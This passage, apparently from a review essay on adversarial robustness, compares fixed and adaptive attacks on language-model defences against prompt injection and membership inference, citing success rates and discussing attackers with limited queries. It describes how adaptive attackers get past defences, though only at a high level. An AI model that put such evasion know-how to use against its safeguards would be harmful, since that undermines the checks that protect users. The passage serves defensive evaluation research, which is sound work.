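### When the attacker adapts to the defence

The largest recent comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks involve language models' safety rules and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. People attacking the defences by hand succeeded in every scenario tested, while a fixed attack succeeded in none.

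Other results are less extreme. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive attacks' average was 11.5 percentage points higher. The adaptive attackers had no access to the models' parameters and only observed the results of earlier attempts, so the increase did not depend on white-box access. Some of the defences that looked best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

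In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a text-based defence held against 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. The uncertainty range for the adaptive figure is 70% to 95%, so the true drop could be large or close to zero. The defence did equally well against an attacker with white-box access and one who saw only the outputs. The output-only attacker had trouble telling whether an attempt had worked, because the model's reply looked like an ordinary answer. Label-only attacks on classifiers don't have this difficulty, since a changed label is easy to recognise.

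The pattern also holds when attackers try to find out whether particular data was used in training, rather than to change a model's output. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tested defences against such attackers. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, one defence held a naive attacker to 0.548, but an adaptive attacker reached 0.694.

The success rates in these studies don't apply to misspelled reviews or distracting sentences, because the goals and targets differ. But the reason for the gap applies to classifiers too. A fixed attack tests whether a defence stops a particular set of inputs, and the defence may stop them by relying on a feature the attacker can easily change, as BiDAF did with the position of the distractor. To address this, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) takes every number it reports from an attacker who knows the defence,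 and marks the one defence for which this required too many resources.

### Attackers who have few queries

One counterargument is that many real attackers are much weaker than those in adaptive tests. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who must evade a victim's detection system without being able to query it. Other attackers can send only a few queries. Suya and colleagues also cite an analysis of real attacks which found that attackers prefer cheap, easily automated methods. For a filter that mostly faces such attackers, a fixed set of common misspellings and reworded advertisements may predict losses better than a gradient attack.

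The reply is a good reason to test weak attackers as well as strong ones, but it doesn't show that few queries mean little damage, since some of the attacks on current language models needed only ten attempts. The access assumption can also become false after the test. A company may begin to return scores, its model's weights may leak, or it may put an encrypted copy of the model on customers' own hardware, where, as Suya and colleagues point out, an attacker could send unlimited queries without ever seeing the parameters.
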